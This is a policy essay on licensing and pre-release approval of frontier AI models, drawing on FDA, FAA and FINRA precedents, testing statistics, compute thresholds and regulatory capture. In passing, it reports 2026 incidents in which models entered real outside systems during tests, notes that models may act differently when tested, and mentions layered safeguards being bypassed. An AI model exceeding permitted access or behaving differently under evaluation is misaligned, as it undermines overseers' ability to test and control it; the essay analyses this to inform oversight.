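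Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless see advantages in combining required tests with a veto. A company that needs the regulator's consent will test more, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would require of itself. The company also has a reason to behave well, since it will need consent again for later products. An evaluator without a veto, as in OpenAI's proposal, would have much less of that influence. Enforcement may also be feasible, as long as frontier training needs huge data centres that outsiders can detect and only a few companies can afford.

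Carpenter and Ezell say their objections do not show that approval is impossible. Federal drug law began in 1906 without a general power to block new drugs, and Congress added safety review only in 1938. AI regulators could similarly start with registration and incident reports while researchers improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell admit that under this gradual approach, the worst harm might come before regulators have learned from experience.

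*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, finds that the FDA's great strength is making companies produce information, though it neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. Drug makers had little reason to find out how their products worked until the FDA could demand evidence, and AI developers now have little reason to be open about theirs. Companies often test models by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the companies choose the methods and the measures of success. A regulator with the power to block a model's release could insist on better methods and measures.

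Requiring approval before release matters because a company is most cooperative when it wants to enter the market. After release, a large technology firm can treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review fits finished applications much better than general-purpose models, because reviewers can't check safety and benefit across uses they don't know about. For general-purpose models, it recommends thorough documentation and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. This only partly supports Amodei, whose four tests don't require reviewers to foresee every use but do depend on measuring rare and severe failures.

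### How much testing can prove

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure (3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20). Fifty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 6%. Three thousand rule out rates above one in 1,000, which is roughly what a large drug trial can show for a side effect that never appears in it. Ruling out rates above one in a billion would take about three billion trials.

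Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to demonstrate that rate. Engineers instead test the components and calculate how likely they are to fail together. If two independent units each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each unit to that level takes about 95,000 hours, which is feasible. The calculation is invalid if one cause can disable both units, and it never applied to MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on one sensor.

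AI developers can also layer their protections by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its answers with a separate program and watching for suspicious accounts. Anderljung and colleagues would add checks outside the AI company, such as having DNA-synthesis firms screen their orders. If three layers each independently missed one attack in 1,000, only one in a billion would get through.

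But the layers probably aren't independent. Sensors fail by accident, but an attacker who gets past the model's training will then look for a way past the filter, and can reuse or share whatever works. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Billions of harmless conversations would then be very weak evidence about the failures that matter.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is more promising. If experts with good tools can't get it to help with an essential step in making a pathogen, it matters much less whether its refusals are reliable. This requires far fewer trials, but the conclusion may no longer hold once someone builds a better tool, and the approach doesn't help with a model that has the ability. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually do for AI what component analysis does for aviation. Examiners would have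 to be able to use it to predict how a model behaves in untested situations, which they can't yet do reliably for a frontier model.

An approval test in 2026 could catch a model with an obvious dangerous skill or safeguards that fail often, but it could not show that the rate of catastrophe is as low as one in a billion. A law that required such proof would amount to a ban.

### Which models to cover

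Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a first way to identify models larger than any that existed in 2023. S. 2938 and California's SB 53 later used the same figure. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers later training as well as the initial stage. A commenter there noted that the largest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Even so, a 10^26 line would miss many of the models that advocates want to test.

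Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has proposed a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. The proposal is somewhat more credible because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

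Lowering the threshold may not help for long. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24, which is also below the new threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but that would bring more and more small developers under it.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November as one basis for limits that companies would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models well enough. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model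 could become much more dangerous while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Covering companies instead of models, as Illinois does with its revenue test, avoids this problem but could miss a small company with a very capable model.

### When to test

Unlike a drug company, which earns nothing from a medicine until it can sell it, an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own coding and research. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model used this way could have a significant impact before release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has therefore proposed regular assessments inside AI companies rather than a single check before each release.

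Events in 2026 support her. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Approval before release would not have prevented this, since the harm happened during testing. A law that required more tests without setting rules for how to run them could make such accidents more common.

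In aviation, a manufacturer needs a special experimental certificate before it flies an unproven aircraft, and the FAA restricts where it may fly and whom it may carry. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues asked for a similar restriction in October 2026, when they called for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*).

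Voluntary assessment inside a company has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A government examiner could see the same material without publishing it and, unlike an invited evaluator, could not be dismissed by the company.

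Regular assessment suits models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can still fix problems that examiners find after release, but it doesn't remove the need for a check before release. The argument for requiring approval first is strongest for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

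## Whether licensing would protect incumbents or be misused by officials

A regulator that can block dangerous models can also block models that compete with an incumbent's, or models from a company the president dislikes. Critics of licensing worried mostly about protection of incumbents in 2023, but since June 2026 they have worried more about misuse by the president.

### How a licence can favour established firms

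A licence can protect established firms even if nobody lobbies for it. Suppose tests, lawyers and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $40 million. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would also spend $30 million while waiting for a three-month review, possibly with no other product to sell.

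Rules that do good overall can still protect incumbents. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who studied the 1962 drug law, notes that large drug companies can afford to prove safety and efficacy far more easily than small innovators can. He also thinks the cost of complying with the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove out many smaller banks. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford paper by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites a median cost of $985 million for bringing a new drug to market. That figure includes the research itself, so the approval rule alone costs less.

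The effect on frontier AI would probably be smaller at first. A company that can spend several hundred million dollars training a model can afford $20 million for a licence, and the price of computing already keeps most start-ups out. But if training gets much cheaper and the licence doesn't, the licence could become the main barrier.

Established firms can also shape the rules. A regulator that doesn't know how to test AI models for hacking ability will ask the companies that do, and their advice may lead it to require every company to follow one leader's existing practice. The FAA similarly depended on industry expertise when it let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX. Officials who hope to work in the industry later also have a reason not to offend it.

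In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler turned such observations into a theory. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but economists have identified him with the idea ever since. The theory relies on a few producers being able to organise and pay for lobbying much more easily than millions of consumers can, as an essay in ProMarket (2021) explains.

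A critic in ProMarket replies that Stigler "overclaims", and aviation regulation suggests where he does. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, while the FAA certified aircraft as safe. Congress ended the board's control over routes after 1978 but kept certification. The board's record is good evidence that officials who choose the competitors will protect the existing ones, but much weaker evidence about officials who check a design against published standards.

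### The objection in 2023

The people who proposed licensing at the May 2023 hearing also named its main danger, which is that it could protect large companies from smaller rivals. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman mentioned burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one couldn't. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules amount to "greenwashing" and keep out small companies. Blumenthal, who backed a licensing plan four months later, warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. In Hendrix's transcript, he also told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around 'em" if a new agency lacked money and scientific expertise.

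Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a fuller objection that June in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that criminals would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They thought licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

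They also expected licensing to leave a handful of companies supplying everyone else. A security flaw in one model would then expose thousands of products, and a job applicant whom one model rejected might be rejected by every employer. The licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

The objection that licensing can't be enforced conflicts with the objection that it would protect incumbents, because a licence that nobody can enforce can't shut out competitors. Both can be true only if law-abiding start-ups comply while criminals and foreign developers don't. That could happen, especially with a licence to train models. It is less likely with a rule about selling access to them, since a company that sells openly is easy to find.

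Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023). He argued that no one can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, so safety rules would lead companies to keep the full model and sell the public a restricted version. In his view, people inside the company would gain a growing advantage because they could study the full model, retrain it and use it to build a better one. He also argued that an unelected licensing board would decide who else could join them, and might become the most powerful group in the world. He preferred to regulate risky uses and to require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

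Much of the inequality Howard feared came about without licensing. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-4's weights. Licensing would make the inequality worse if it stopped others from training or publishing a comparable model. This is a strong argument against licensing development, but a weaker one against testing hosted models before release. Howard also maintained that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That distinction is less reassuring after the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. If testing counts as use, a law regulating use would have to cover tests that developers run in their own laboratories.

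Guha and colleagues cited studies that found better service in health occupations after states began to license them. They also cited a 2015 White House report that found licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations, and research linking spending by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health workers. They concluded that licensing is particularly prone to capture.

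### Exemptions, conflicts of interest and motives

Supporters of licensing usually answer that the law can exempt small developers, as Altman suggested and as Illinois does with its revenue test. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required a licence only from dominant platforms. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT, so a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. A threshold based on computing power or capability would cover such a company, but it would also impose the costs the exemption was meant to avoid.

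Legislators sometimes favour small firms. Stigler himself reported that under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. But the small refineries had owners who could complain to Congress, whereas an exemption for start-ups has to protect companies that don't exist yet and so can't lobby.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to limit capture, but gives no details, such as how long an official must wait before joining a company. Such rules would help, but they would do little to reduce the regulator's dependence on company expertise. Very strict rules could increase that dependence by discouraging people who understand frontier models from taking government jobs.

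Another reply is that a proposer's self-interest does not show that the proposal is wrong. A large bakery may support hygiene inspections because they burden its rivals, and the inspections may still prevent food poisoning. Opponents have interests too, since a company that publishes its model weights benefits if nobody can forbid publication. Senators should therefore give less weight to what a company says about its motives and more to the terms it asks for. Altman asked for a licence that the government could revoke, with the heaviest burden on the leading companies. A firm that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for those terms, though he risked little by asking while Congress was far from passing anything.

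### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed prior-approval system. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said (Lima-Strong 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed. In 2023 Microsoft had called for licensing both large models and the data centres that run them.

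Altman still supported some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". But he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He thought the government's standards institute could help set AI standards but wasn't necessary. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noticed that Altman barely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up repeatedly two years earlier.

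Rent-seeking is when a firm uses government to gain profits it couldn't earn by competing. If Altman had wanted licensing for that reason in 2023, he should have wanted it more in 2025, when OpenAI was larger and ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users. His reversal is therefore some evidence against the simplest version of the rent-seeking charge.

Altman's apparent reversal on licensing doesn't rule out self-interest, because his company's interests had changed. By 2025 he was telling senators that America's lead over China was not large, and an American licence would slow OpenAI without stopping a Chinese developer. Self-interest could explain both positions, but so could a sincere change of mind or a new government. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, who guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting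 in with the mood. Altman was also addressing a different question, since he had proposed a licence for future systems and Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general.

The testimony is weak evidence about why Altman wanted licensing. It is better evidence that a law can't depend on the industry's continued support.

### How the government came to control releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a process in which such models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Later that month the White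 House invited company leaders to watch President Trump sign an order, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Lawfare reported that Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", a passage Adam Conner quotes in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

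Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not easily separate out those users, so it shut both models down for everyone. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and been assured that it was safe. The government then acted on verbal evidence, without an expert evaluation report, after another private company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic negotiated privately to get the controls lifted. It brought Fable back with tighter safeguards and sent more requests to weaker models.

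On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested this. Altman called it "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes that likely, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate with the government, which is also its customer.

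The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders couldn't learn which tests a model had to pass or whether there was a passing score.

### Official discretion and statutory licensing

Londoño of the Cato Institute calls the system that emerged in the summer of 2026 licensing in disguise. Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress, which rarely agrees with Cato about regulation, calls it de facto licensing. Londoño thinks it might be worse than a formal "FDA for AI". He dislikes the FDA's methods, but says the agency at least follows an established process, has to make decisions on technical grounds and answers to Congress. Conner worries that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back a model while approving one from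 a company in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't claim that either happened.

OpenAI waited for officials to clear GPT-5.6, though it had no legal duty to apply and there were no published tests. This was approval regulation of a single model, and only loosely "licensing", because OpenAI did not need a permit to operate.

Both writers want Congress to set rules. Londoño would limit them to significant risks, require public reasons for decisions and give companies a way to appeal. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, so his complaint is mainly about who can check such a decision.

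The episode is strong evidence that officials can take models off the market without a licensing law. Congress had written no such law, the president had disclaimed one, and the government still took two models off the market within two weeks. Anyone who opposes licensing in order to keep developers free has to account for the powers officials already hold. Conner also points to the Defense Department's court fight to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

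The episode is much weaker evidence about how a statutory regulator would behave. A statute could require written reasons and let a court overturn an arbitrary refusal. But it would leave the export-control power in place unless Congress removed it, and it would give officials permanent power over every company that needs their consent. Carpenter and Ezell see that power as encouraging good behaviour, but it also gives a company a reason to please a president who wants more flattering answers from a model. Londoño himself says the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons, so a statute offers only partial protection.

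Appeals may also come too late, because a model would be outdated by the time a company won in court a year later. Congress could reduce this problem by letting companies release a model unless the regulator objected with reasons by a fixed date. The FDA already does this for clinical trials, which a company may start 30 days after applying unless the agency orders a hold.

These events also show little about regulatory capture. Stigler's theory predicts rules that help leading firms, but the export controls badly hurt one of them. Anthropic's competitors may have gained customers while its models were offline, but nobody has shown that they arranged the controls. The choice of partners for an early release is more worrying for competition, because those companies can use a better model before their rivals.

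### A regulator that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement on 14 July. His Frontier AI Standards Body would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States. Three days after his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

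Such a body could pay for expertise that a government agency struggles to afford, and its staff would be further from the president's control. FINRA's disciplinary decisions can be appealed to the SEC and then to a federal court, which is more recourse than Anthropic had in June. The plan's obvious weakness is its funding. In the Council's analysis, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare the plan to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public governors more seats than industry representatives, but public governors can also develop conflicts of interest.

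Under the proposal, only non-industry money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Evaluators would also be guaranteed access to models, which each company now grants at its discretion. Security would be harder to arrange. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets, which FINRA has never had to handle.

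FINRA is also an inexact precedent for the body Hassabis proposes. It licenses brokerage firms and their staff but does not decide whether each share is safe to buy, whereas Hassabis's body would examine every frontier model. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can discipline one without endangering its budget. A frontier AI body might have six members, and while membership remained voluntary, it could lose a sixth of its funding if a company that disliked its results left.
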